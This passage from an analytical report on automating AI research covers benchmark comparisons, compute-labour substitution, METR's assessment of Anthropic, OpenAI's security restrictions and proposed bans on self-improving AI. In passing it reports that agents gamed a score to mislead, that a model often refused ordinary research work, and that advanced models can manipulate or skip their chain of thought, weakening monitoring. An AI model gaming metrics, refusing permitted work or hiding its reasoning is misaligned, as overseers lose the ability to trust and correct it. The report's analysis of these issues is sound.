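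### The same models on different tests

The five studies tested different parts of research:

| Study | Who picks the problem? | When does feedback come? | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | The test's designers | After each experiment, often within hours | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 |
| InnovationEval | The designers set the goal, the agent picks the method | After each training run | GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 (both knew the paper) |
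| Shadow evaluations | The authors of the original papers | AI reviews during the work, experts' verdict at the end | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Next-step comparison | Anthropic's researchers | None, because the model makes one proposal | Mythos Preview |
| 117 papers | The agent, within a given field | The agent's own checks, outside reviews at the end | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 |

One simple explanation for the disagreement is that TasteVal's best result came from a newer model. TasteVal also covered most of the models in the other studies, which makes it possible to check:

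| Model | TasteVal multiplier | TasteVal final score (expert = 1) | Result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.21 | 0.60 | No paper of 39 good enough for a leading conference |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.78 | No paper of 39 good enough for a leading conference |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.92 | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 | Two papers rejected, with 1 and 2 out of 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 | Fell short of SDPO despite knowing the paper |
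| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 | Fell short of SDPO despite knowing the paper |

The age of the models may explain much of why the 117 papers failed, since those agents were also well behind the experts on TasteVal. It can't explain the other failures. Opus 4.8 matched the best experts on TasteVal, yet it wrote two papers that experts rejected outright. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 beat the experts on TasteVal and still couldn't match SDPO.

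TasteVal's separate coding agent doesn't explain the difference either. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself, its multiplier was 0.80, almost the same as the 0.84 it achieved when a separate agent wrote the code.

A more important difference is who the models were compared with. TasteVal's experts worked for a median of 67 hours on a problem that someone else had chosen. The authors in the shadow evaluations had spent months on their questions, and the inventors of SDPO had produced an idea worth copying. A model can match an expert's 67 hours of work and still fall far short of a team's work over several months. Many of TasteVal's experts might also have failed to write a NeurIPS paper in six days.

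Feedback also explains part of the difference between these results. On TasteVal, an agent that drops a good idea or trusts a lucky result soon sees its score stop rising. In the shadow evaluations, the only warnings came from reviewers, and the agents didn't know which criticisms were fatal. But feedback can't be the whole explanation, since InnovationEval's agents had a score and used it to mislead. They lacked a known recipe that would raise the score enough.

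The tests all show that models handle uncertain evidence badly. Fable 5.1 rarely checked whether a gain on TasteVal was due to luck, and it abandoned SDPO after a few bad results. The agents in the shadow evaluations dismissed their best hypotheses after small experiments. This problem is narrower than a general lack of taste, and a company could train models to overcome it, because a program can check whether a claimed improvement holds up over ten more runs.

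### What repeated trials would show

Jaffe and Sherburn already ran each model six times per task. A seventh run would add little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between tasks. A model's multipliers often vary by orders of magnitude from one task to another. Doubling the number of tasks to 16 would narrow Opus 5.5's interval to roughly 1.4 to 3.6, if its average stayed the same.

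The shadow evaluations need more runs and more questions. Before the experiment, twelve of the collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that a paper would get at least a weak acceptance. If each paper really had a 30% chance, two papers would both be rejected 49% of the time, so the two rejections are very weak evidence against that estimate, though the very low scores are stronger evidence. With the same 30% chance, twenty papers would all be rejected less than 0.1% of the time. Running the same question ten times would also show whether an agent always abandons the promising approach or sometimes gets it right by luck.

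Old questions don't work for long as a test of new models, because a new model's better score might come from memory. InnovationEval found this problem when later models had learned the SDPO paper. Each round of testing needs unpublished questions, and both the old and new models should attempt them, so that higher scores on an easier set aren't mistaken for progress.

The most useful addition to the test would be a human comparison group. Researchers who didn't write the original paper could get the same question, budget and six days as the agents, and the authors could grade all the papers without knowing which ones people wrote. If the human papers were also rejected, the test would mainly show that six days is too short. If they were clearly better, the agents' failure would be due to poor judgment. Graders may recognise AI-written papers by their style, so an editor might first have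 to rewrite all the papers in the same style.

Weak agents could also be useful if they made many attempts and someone could pick out the good papers. An agent that writes a good paper one time in ten has an 88% chance of writing at least one in twenty attempts. On the shadow evaluations' budget, those attempts would cost up to $60,000 in model use. Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether their AI reviewers could find the good paper, because those reviewers saw only bad ones. Zhang and colleagues used 200 human papers to test the reviewer that reads only the text. They judged that its reviews favoured accepting 76% of the papers ICLR had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. If one in ten of the agents' papers were good, and the reviewer were as accurate on them as on human papers, only about 14% of the papers it passed would be good.

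## Can research labour replace experiment compute?

On TasteVal, the best model needed less than half an expert's chip time to reach the same score, so skilled research labour can already replace some experiment compute. If labour can replace most of that compute, a company with enough AI researchers could keep speeding up with the chips it has. Otherwise, extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another.

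### Two formulas for research output

Let *L* be research labour, from people and AI together, and let *C* be experiment compute, with both equal to 1 today. One simple formula for research output is

*L*<sup>0.5</sup> × *C*<sup>0.5</sup>

and another is

(0.5/*L* + 0.5/*C*)<sup>−1</sup>

Both formulas give an output of 1 today and 2 if labour and compute both double. But if labour grows tenfold and compute stays fixed, output rises 3.2-fold in the first formula and only 1.8-fold in the second. In the second, output stays below 2 however much labour grows, because 0.5/*L* shrinks towards zero while 0.5/*C* stays at 0.5.

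The second formula is Amdahl's law again, applied to a project that spends half its time on labour and half on experiments. Faster labour shortens only the labour half. Under the first formula, researchers can use spare labour to get more out of each experiment, for instance by planning it better or finding a smaller test that answers the same question.

To define the elasticity, suppose that wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. A company that wants the same output as cheaply as possible will then use more compute for each unit of labour. The elasticity is the percentage by which that ratio rises, which is 1 in the first formula and 0.5 in the second. Both belong to a family that economists call CES, for constant elasticity of substitution:

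(0.5*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + 0.5*C*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

where *ρ* is 1 − 1/*σ* and *σ* is the elasticity. (The first formula is the limit as *σ* approaches 1.) With compute fixed, the family gives these outputs:

| Elasticity | 10x labour | 100x labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3x | 30x | None |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | None |
| 0.83 | 2.8x | 6.0x | 32x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 1.98x | 2x |

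An elasticity below 1 always puts a ceiling on output, and near that ceiling only more compute, or better use of compute, helps much. But the ceiling may be too high to matter for years. In the 0.83 row, an example Davidson uses for Forethought, it is 32 times today's pace. The ceiling also depends on the weights. If compute had a weight of 0.2 in the second formula instead of 0.5, the ceiling would be 5x.

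Whitfill and Wu show why so much depends on which side of 1 the elasticity lies. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, algorithms of quality *A* improve at the rate

*θA*<sup>*φ*</sup> *F*(*C*, *L*)<sup>*λ*</sup>

where *F* is a CES formula like those above and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* describes whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and *λ* allows for the waste when many researchers work at once. Once AI can do all the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so *L* grows along with *A*.

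If the elasticity is above 1, progress on fixed chips becomes explosive when *φ* + *λ* exceeds 1, which earlier research suggests is possible. If it is below 1, *F* approaches its ceiling, and progress becomes explosive only when *φ* alone exceeds 1. If *φ* did exceed 1, even a fixed number of human researchers would be enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. So in their model, compute is a lasting barrier if the elasticity is below 1, but may not be if it is above 1.

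### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu then estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over those years. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, the two inputs should be good substitutes. The test is a regression of

ln(*C*/*L*) on ln(*w*/*r*)

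where *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. The slope is the elasticity, and it came out at 2.58. At that value, a doubling of wages relative to compute prices would make a company use about six times as much compute per employee.

Their second version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. This builds in the sceptics' argument that the tests that count must grow with the largest models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

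The answers differ because the first version uses the price of a calculation and the second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Calculations became cheaper, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. In the first version, this means they bought more compute as it became cheaper, whereas in the second it means they kept paying for experiments as prices rose because they couldn't do without them.

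The data can't show which version is right. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The worst gap is in research compute, for which Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year, so the number of near-frontier experiments is constant by assumption. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

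Epoch AI has since estimated that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. The definitions may differ, but this puts the ratio of experiments to training at nine to one, instead of the assumed one to three. The error would affect the estimates only if the true ratio changed over the decade, because being wrong by the same factor every year would only shift the constant in the regression. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the ratio changed.

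Whitfill and Wu checked their results by dropping years, using only DeepMind's data, and changing how they calculated prices. The second estimate stayed near or below zero every time. The first was less stable, falling to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 with a different method for compute prices. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, which implies a ceiling on output. This may not matter much in practice, since with equal weights the ceiling would be more than 300 times today's output.

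### Later estimates

Later work has mostly assumed an elasticity of 1 and estimated the weight of each input. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) give compute an exponent of about two thirds, which leaves one third for labour. With compute fixed, ten times the labour then raises output only 2.2-fold, and doubling output takes eight times the labour.

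That is enough to reverse the conclusion of a common argument for runaway progress. The returns to research are the percentage by which algorithms improve for each 1% increase in research effort. According to the argument, if these returns are above 1 and AI does all the research, progress on fixed chips keeps accelerating. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. But with compute fixed and labour's exponent at one third, a 1% increase in labour raises research effort by only a third of 1%. The returns to labour alone are then about 0.4 to 0.6, which is below 1.

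We can also estimate the weights from a company's budget. If the company divides its money as efficiently as possible, each input's share of spending equals its exponent. Cunningham and colleagues use this rule, and cite a 2024 estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. That estimate agrees with Ho and Whitfill, but budgets set before agents could do much research may be a poor guide to current ones.

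Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on the elasticity inconclusive, so they ask instead how much each gain in AI capability adds to research effort, by any route. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, raised research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code. If staff became four times as productive between the two releases, as Anthropic's survey found, the gain was about 9% per point.

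Even 9% is probably too high, because the fourfold figure is self-reported and labour is only part of research effort. But the 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI's contribution was growing, so the latest models may have added more per point than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out reaching the threshold soon.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR based its finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled on just over eleven weeks of work at the company, from August 12 to October 29. The METR team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

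METR measured Anthropic's progress using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz points out that the choice of Anthropic models matters too. The public releases alone could show steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, but including the unreleased models makes continuing acceleration more convincing.

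METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when progress first sped up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

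METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is the finding that matters most for the dispute about compute, but outsiders can't check it because most of METR's key evidence was redacted, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the aim was to remove information that could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers with full access might disagree about it.

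The assessment also had limits besides redaction. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. The benchmarks cover only well-specified tasks, and many scores are close to the maximum. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access because it criticised the redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work.

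A doubling on these benchmarks is still much more than some informed people expected. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

Cotra gets from doubled progress to a labour uplift of about 10 by first separating the contribution of algorithms from that of training compute. Suppose each used to add one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and training compute still adds one, algorithms have to add three, which is three times their old rate. If algorithms used to supply two thirds of the progress, they need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain.

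In the first formula, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so doubling progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.

Cotra then raises the figure to about 10 because ideas get harder to find. The human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI has to supply more labour each month to maintain the new pace.

The squaring comes from the first formula, so the estimate depends heavily on how well labour replaces compute. If the elasticity is 0.83, the range of four to nine becomes 4.5 to 12. If it is 1 but labour's exponent is one third, as Ho and Whitfill's figures imply, the range is 8 to 27. In the second formula, no amount of labour could triple algorithmic progress, because output can't exceed 2. METR's finding therefore counts against a very low elasticity, but only if labour produced the progress without unusual growth in experiment compute.

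Using Anthropic's code output in the second quarter of 2026, Kwa estimated a smaller labour uplift of about 2.5. Under the first formula, algorithms would then improve 1.6 times as fast. If algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally, overall progress would be only 1.3 times as fast, at the bottom of METR's range. Labour uplift has probably grown since the second quarter, but it would have had to quadruple within months to reach Cotra's figure. Either Kwa's method misses most of AI's contribution, or something besides labour uplift also grew.

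### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the missing input is experiment compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. Anthropic had good reason to buy more experiment compute, because when agents can write ten experiments in the time a person needs for one, chips to run them become more valuable.

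Tadepalli takes a formula from Greenblatt's model, in which research output is proportional to

*L*<sup>0.55</sup> × *C*<sup>0.45</sup>

With compute fixed, doubling output takes 2<sup>1/0.55</sup>, or 3.5, times the labour. If compute doubles as well, it takes only twice the labour.

In this formula, the value of one more chip depends on the ratio of labour to compute. If AI doubles labour and chip prices stay the same, the company should buy chips until compute has doubled too. Labour then contributes 55% of the increase, measured in logarithms, and compute 45%. An AI-written summary, Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), reports that under this split, 44 of the 80 percentage points that METR credits to AI remain credited to AI and 36 are credited to compute instead. The remaining 20% has other causes.

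The reply also makes Kwa's estimate easier to believe. If labour and experiment compute grew together, doubling or tripling algorithmic progress would take only two to three times the labour, and 2.5 is in the middle of that range. But compute would also need to have grown by the same factor beyond its earlier trend, because steady growth can't explain an acceleration. If ideas became harder to find, both figures would be somewhat higher.

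Tadepalli's weakest assumption is that chips cost the same however many Anthropic buys. Extra chips for experiments have to come from a tight market, or be diverted from training and serving customers. If the cost per chip rises with the quantity, a company buys fewer, and AI accounts for more of the progress. But for AI to account for 80% of what labour and compute achieved together, the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. AI's share could also be that high if Anthropic was slow to adjust, but it would have to have made less than a third of the ideal increase in compute after a year. Tadepalli would find that shocking in a company that constantly reviews its use of compute.

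A larger exponent for labour would also bring AI's share back up, but the available budget estimates suggest a smaller one, because staff cost less than research compute. So the argument doesn't depend much on the exact formula. Its main weakness is the lack of direct evidence that experiment compute grew unusually fast. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That shows Anthropic could afford many more experiments, but the total includes training and serving customers, and a steady fourfold increase each year isn't an acceleration.

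METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, so it may have seen the missing figures and taken them into account. Tadepalli relies on public evidence, including METR's interviews. One researcher said the team was short of ideas and compute but no longer short of code. This is consistent with METR finding no bottleneck if Anthropic can buy more chips when it needs them. In that case, METR's finding doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating if the supply of chips stopped growing.

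Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. Suppose AI doubles a company's research labour, the company responds by doubling its experiment compute, and output doubles. Without the extra chips, output would have risen only 1.46-fold, so AI directly contributed 55% of the increase on a log scale. But AI caused the whole increase, because the company would have had no reason to buy the chips without it.

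The right meaning depends on the decision being made. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is crossed when progress doubles its old rate and the doubling is plausibly due to AI rather than growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it, while the company has said that it "may imminently" do so. Tadepalli's split would make it harder to establish that the threshold has been crossed. It also strengthens the case for limiting research compute, which Tadepalli favours, because limits would remove a large part of the acceleration even if agents kept improving.

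### Data that would settle it

Both formulas at the start give the same output when labour and compute grow together. If the two have been growing together at Anthropic, researchers can't estimate the elasticity from its recent progress, however precisely METR measures that progress. They need cases in which one input grew much more than the other.

The simplest useful data would be a monthly record of how much compute went to experiments, final training runs, research agents and customers, starting before coding agents came into use. Together with the number of researchers, it would show whether experiment compute grew faster after October 2025, as Tadepalli assumes. Agents need their own entry because they supply labour but run on chips, so with a fixed stock of chips, more agents can mean fewer experiments. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding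 agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and agents, how fast their algorithms improve, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments confidentially collect sensitive figures, such as the distribution of compute, and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three public measures and includes a first snapshot of the company's figures. Because the dispute is about a change over time, a history of these figures would be more useful than a snapshot.

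Records alone can't separate cause from effect, because companies buy chips when they expect research to go well. An experiment could do so, and Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues would randomise labour as well. The differences in labour would have to be large, because with twice the labour and the same compute, the two formulas predict output of 1.41 and 1.33, too close to tell apart in research as noisy as this. With ten times the labour, they predict 3.2 and 1.8. A company couldn't give some of its teams ten times as many good researchers, but it could give them ten times as much agent time if the agents were good enough to do the same work.

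A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, and people are poor judges of what speeds up their own work. But managers who already decide whether to hire people or buy chips might have useful views on how the two compare.

Even a perfect experiment this year wouldn't show whether the answer changes as models grow, which is the question that separates Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. A company could investigate this in its own records by looking, for each improvement in its last few models, for the smallest experiment that correctly predicted the benefit at full scale. If those experiments stayed about the same size while training runs grew tenfold, researchers could keep learning from small tests. If those experiments also grew tenfold, the sceptics would be right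 that the decisive tests have to be run near frontier scale.

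## Access, security and human review inside AI laboratories

An agent with the skill to run an experiment may still lack permission to run it. Companies decide which clusters, files and networks an agent can reach, how much computing power it can use, and whose approval it needs.

In the made-up project about putting the hardest mathematics problems last, the agent might first look for earlier experiments on the order of training data. If another team keeps its results confidential, the agent can't read them, even though they're written down. Its compute allocation may cover only the small test, and somebody has to approve the larger run. If its environment has no internet connection, a person has to bring in any new dataset. The model may also refuse part of the work, as Fable 5 often did on TasteVal.

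How much these rules slow a project depends on how often the agent has to stop for approval. Suppose it runs 20 two-hour experiments one after another, and a manager takes four hours to answer each request. The work takes 120 hours if every experiment needs its own approval, but 44 if the manager approves a budget for all 20 at the start. The manager then loses the chance to stop a pointless experiment partway through the series, but the budget limits the waste.

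Secrecy between companies holds research back too. Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment to avoid helping competitors, and METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Other laboratories may therefore use their chips to repeat experiments that Anthropic has already run.

### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August 2026

OpenAI has published rare data on how security rules affect research. On July 20, after a security incident involving its own agents, it shut down a training service that ran containers, which are closed-off environments for running programs. After the shutdown and new restrictions, compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Other research continued, and some of the affected work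 restarted under stronger controls. Until August 6, most of the compute for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models went to testing the new safety and security measures.

The August 7 rule confined only Astra to more secure environments. In the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

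OpenAI gave only percentages, but they are enough to work out how large Astra's share was. If *A* is Astra's earlier allocation and *O* is the allocation to all other models, then

0.172 × *O* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*

so *O* was about 2.9 times *A*. Astra had roughly a quarter of the total, and the total fell by only about 2%.

Research may have slowed by more than that, because an hour of chip time can be less useful on another model than on Astra. About 15% of all chip time moved off Astra, including 13% that went to other models. If every hour had been equally valuable before, and the hours moved to other models became half as valuable, the loss was about 9%, or 15% if those hours were worth nothing.

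OpenAI thinks researchers switched some of their training and experiments to other models, and staff gave similar accounts. However, the figures cover only one week of reinforcement learning. Astra's allocation had already fallen in July, and much of what was left went to testing safeguards. Some of those tests may have been about to end anyway, in which case the new rule displaced less research than the 59.2% suggests.

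The July restrictions disrupted research more than the August one because they left researchers no easy alternative. The restrictions affected a service that training depended on, and teams had to change how they worked before they could use the chips fully again. In August, researchers could switch to another model. A laboratory can therefore adapt quickly to a restriction on one model, but a restriction on shared infrastructure can slow much of its research for weeks.

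Even the narrower rule delays some research, which the allocation data don't show. The chips may stay busy with other work, but an experiment that needs Astra still has to wait, and results from a weaker model may not hold for Astra.

### More code than people can read

Human review can hold up work an agent has finished. Anthropic expects that once Claude writes code as well as its staff do, they will stop writing code and only review Claude's. It expects review to become the bottleneck in AI development if they can't keep up. Wilmers and colleagues found that review was already becoming the bottleneck at the company. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading code would need eight hours to read eight times as much with the same care.

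In response, Anthropic has Claude review every proposed change before it enters the codebase. When the company ran this tool on past changes, it found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. Those bugs had reached users in code written by skilled engineers.

This is good evidence that automated review adds something to the checks Anthropic already had. It is weaker evidence that the tool could replace human reviewers, because the sample contains only bugs that got past the existing checks. Anthropic would also need to know how many bugs Claude would miss that people catch, and how much time people would lose to false alarms.

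Catching a third of the bugs also isn't enough to offset an eightfold increase in code. If each line were as likely as before to cause an incident, preventing a third of the incidents would still leave more than five times the original number. To keep incidents level, Claude would have to write safer code than people do, or the reviewer would have to get much better. Anthropic thinks Claude's code is now roughly as good as people's and will be better within a year. But if the same model writes and reviews the code, it may make a mistake and then overlook it for the same reason.

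Research code is harder to check than a chat service like claude.ai, where people notice an outage. If a bug makes a training method look one point better than it is, the program still runs, and the team may spend the next month building on a false result.

Human review also makes someone accountable for the work. Claude can find a bug, but a company can't hold Claude responsible for approving a dangerous training run. The person who approves the work has to understand it well enough to know when to refuse, and that is getting harder. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

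A company could ask people to review only the most important decisions. At OpenAI, people still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. There are few such decisions, so human review need not delay research much if people can trust the evidence that agents prepare. If people have to check that evidence line by line, review will become a bottleneck again.

### Trust and capability pull in opposite directions

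A better model gives a company reasons both to relax its rules and to tighten them. It makes fewer mistakes, so it needs less supervision, but it could also do more damage if it misbehaved or if somebody stole it. The likely effects differ from one limit to another:

| Limit | If agents make fewer mistakes | If agents could do more harm |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each run | Loosens | Tightens for the largest runs |
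| Compute allocation | Loosens, because agents waste less | Tightens for the riskiest models |
| Line-by-line code review | Loosens | Tightens for security code |
| Isolated environments | Changes little | Tightens |
| Secrecy about results | Changes little | Tightens, because leaks matter more |
| Model refusals | Loosens if models refuse less harmless work | Tightens for dangerous work |

Companies can learn from everyday work whether an agent is competent. For a year, Anthropic's staff have had to correct Claude or take over from it less and less often, even on the most open-ended tasks. This gives the company a reason to approve fewer of Claude's actions and read less of its work.

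Showing that an agent won't cause serious harm takes a lot of evidence. If a model completes 10,000 sessions without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company running 100,000 sessions a week would have about 30 serious incidents a week. A new model also starts without a record, and a clean record means little if monitoring would have missed the incidents.

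Monitoring may be getting less reliable. Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that advanced models such as Astra can manipulate this text, and that models can now finish some complex tasks without writing any. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, therefore expects AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". If he is right, labs could tighten security limits even as agents get better at their ordinary work.

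Some of this tightening happens automatically when a model reaches a developer's own safety threshold. Astra's restrictions followed from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards that a dangerous ability requires. But reaching a threshold does not necessarily stop a model's development. By early September, OpenAI had rated Astra's hacking abilities critical and had begun to release the model.

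Anthropic's threshold for the pace of AI progress is only an early warning. METR thinks the company's July models may already have crossed it, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

Thresholds like these hold only as long as the company that sets them sticks to them. Pachocki wants the leading developers' frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors, governments and international bodies enforcing them.

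### Proposed bans on self-improving AI

A law would stop companies from lifting such limits whenever they became inconvenient. Congress had done little to restrain the industry when *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported in September on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules in place. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but it has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

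The bill would affect automated research most directly by banning AI systems with any of six "precursor" traits, one of which is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that this would outlaw models already in use, since the bill's sponsors have said that today's models can automate research. The article adds that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once, without defining it, and that a person could commit a crime through recklessness as well as on purpose.

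The wording is a problem because automation is a matter of degree, as Epoch AI's ratings of research tasks show. A court would also have to decide how much acceleration counts as great, when even METR's estimates for Anthropic vary widely. The sponsors want to pause advanced AI, so they may not regard the effect on today's models as a mistake. But a pause on development would let people keep using existing models, while a ban on possession wouldn't.

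In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, and thought it might win some Republican votes. When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, so the narrower bill might have the same problem of definition.

Representative Ro Khanna has planned a different bill. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own goals, containment or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would license training and set standards for isolated test environments and for air gaps, which physically separate computers from outside networks. Independent auditors inside every leading laboratory would report to the agency. Employees who disabled logging or containment could face criminal penalties.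 The bill would give legal force to several rules that managers can now change quickly.

On December 7, California lawmakers introduced a package of AI bills. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that it includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, stronger human oversight and emergency shutdown plans.

How much any such ban slowed research would depend on how much human work it required. A company might try to avoid a ban by having an employee approve each new stage, so that people still took part in the research. Research would hardly slow down if a quick signature were enough, but it could slow down a great deal if the employee had to understand every change first.

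### The price of slowing down

The main argument for keeping limits is that safety work takes time. AISI warns that faster AI research could outpace efforts to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. It adds that as AI does more of the work, each generation of models has more influence on the next. An unnoticed flaw in one model could therefore affect its successors.

Checks made just before a model's release may come too late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) points out that risks now appear while companies are still developing a model, as they did at OpenAI in July. AISI wants to help the industry agree on better technical controls but isn't asking for the power to impose them.

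Faster progress increases both the benefits and the drawbacks of these limits. If capabilities advance twice as fast and a safety test still takes two weeks, models will have advanced twice as far by the time the results arrive. A two-week pause also gives up what used to be four weeks of progress.

Some of that lost progress could have made people safer. Pachocki thinks the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is that people need them to build defences. Kahn calls this circular, because the proposed protection against powerful AI is more powerful AI. The need for defences is still a good reason to exempt defensive research from a limit where possible, but a weaker reason to have no limits. Pachocki also argues that no laboratory can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

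OpenAI's experience suggests that companies can use part of a slowdown for safety work. In late July and early August, most of Astra's reinforcement learning compute went to testing safeguards. But when the August rule freed chips from Astra, researchers used many of them to train and test other models. Limits on one kind of research don't guarantee more safety research unless a company or regulator also decides how the freed chips are used.

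Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. But a company that slows down alone risks falling behind competitors that don't. A national law would reduce this problem among American companies but not between countries, so the Sanders–Casar bill and Khanna's plan both also call for international agreements and export controls.

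## Forecasts of which barriers fall first

### What eight researchers expected in 2024

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers which parts of their work AI would take over within five years. They all named engineering, especially writing and debugging code, and disagreed mainly about how soon AI would take it over. Two expected that by 2029 agents would write code and run experiments from a plain-language description, which might automate half or more of their work. Two others expected only modest help, and one researcher thought a productivity gain of 20% to 50% would be extremely optimistic. The remaining four expected useful assistants that would take over few tasks completely.

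In *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), the full report, Owen also sorted research tasks by how easy they seemed to automate:

| Owen's rating in 2024 | Tasks | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | Writing prototype code, debugging, monitoring training runs | Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, and OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs |
| Unclear | Detailed planning, making code run faster, organising training across many chips | Claude made a small training program 52 times faster, and Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than experts on TasteVal |
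| Harder | High-level planning, analysing results | People still set priorities at OpenAI, and strong models rarely checked whether a gain was due to luck |

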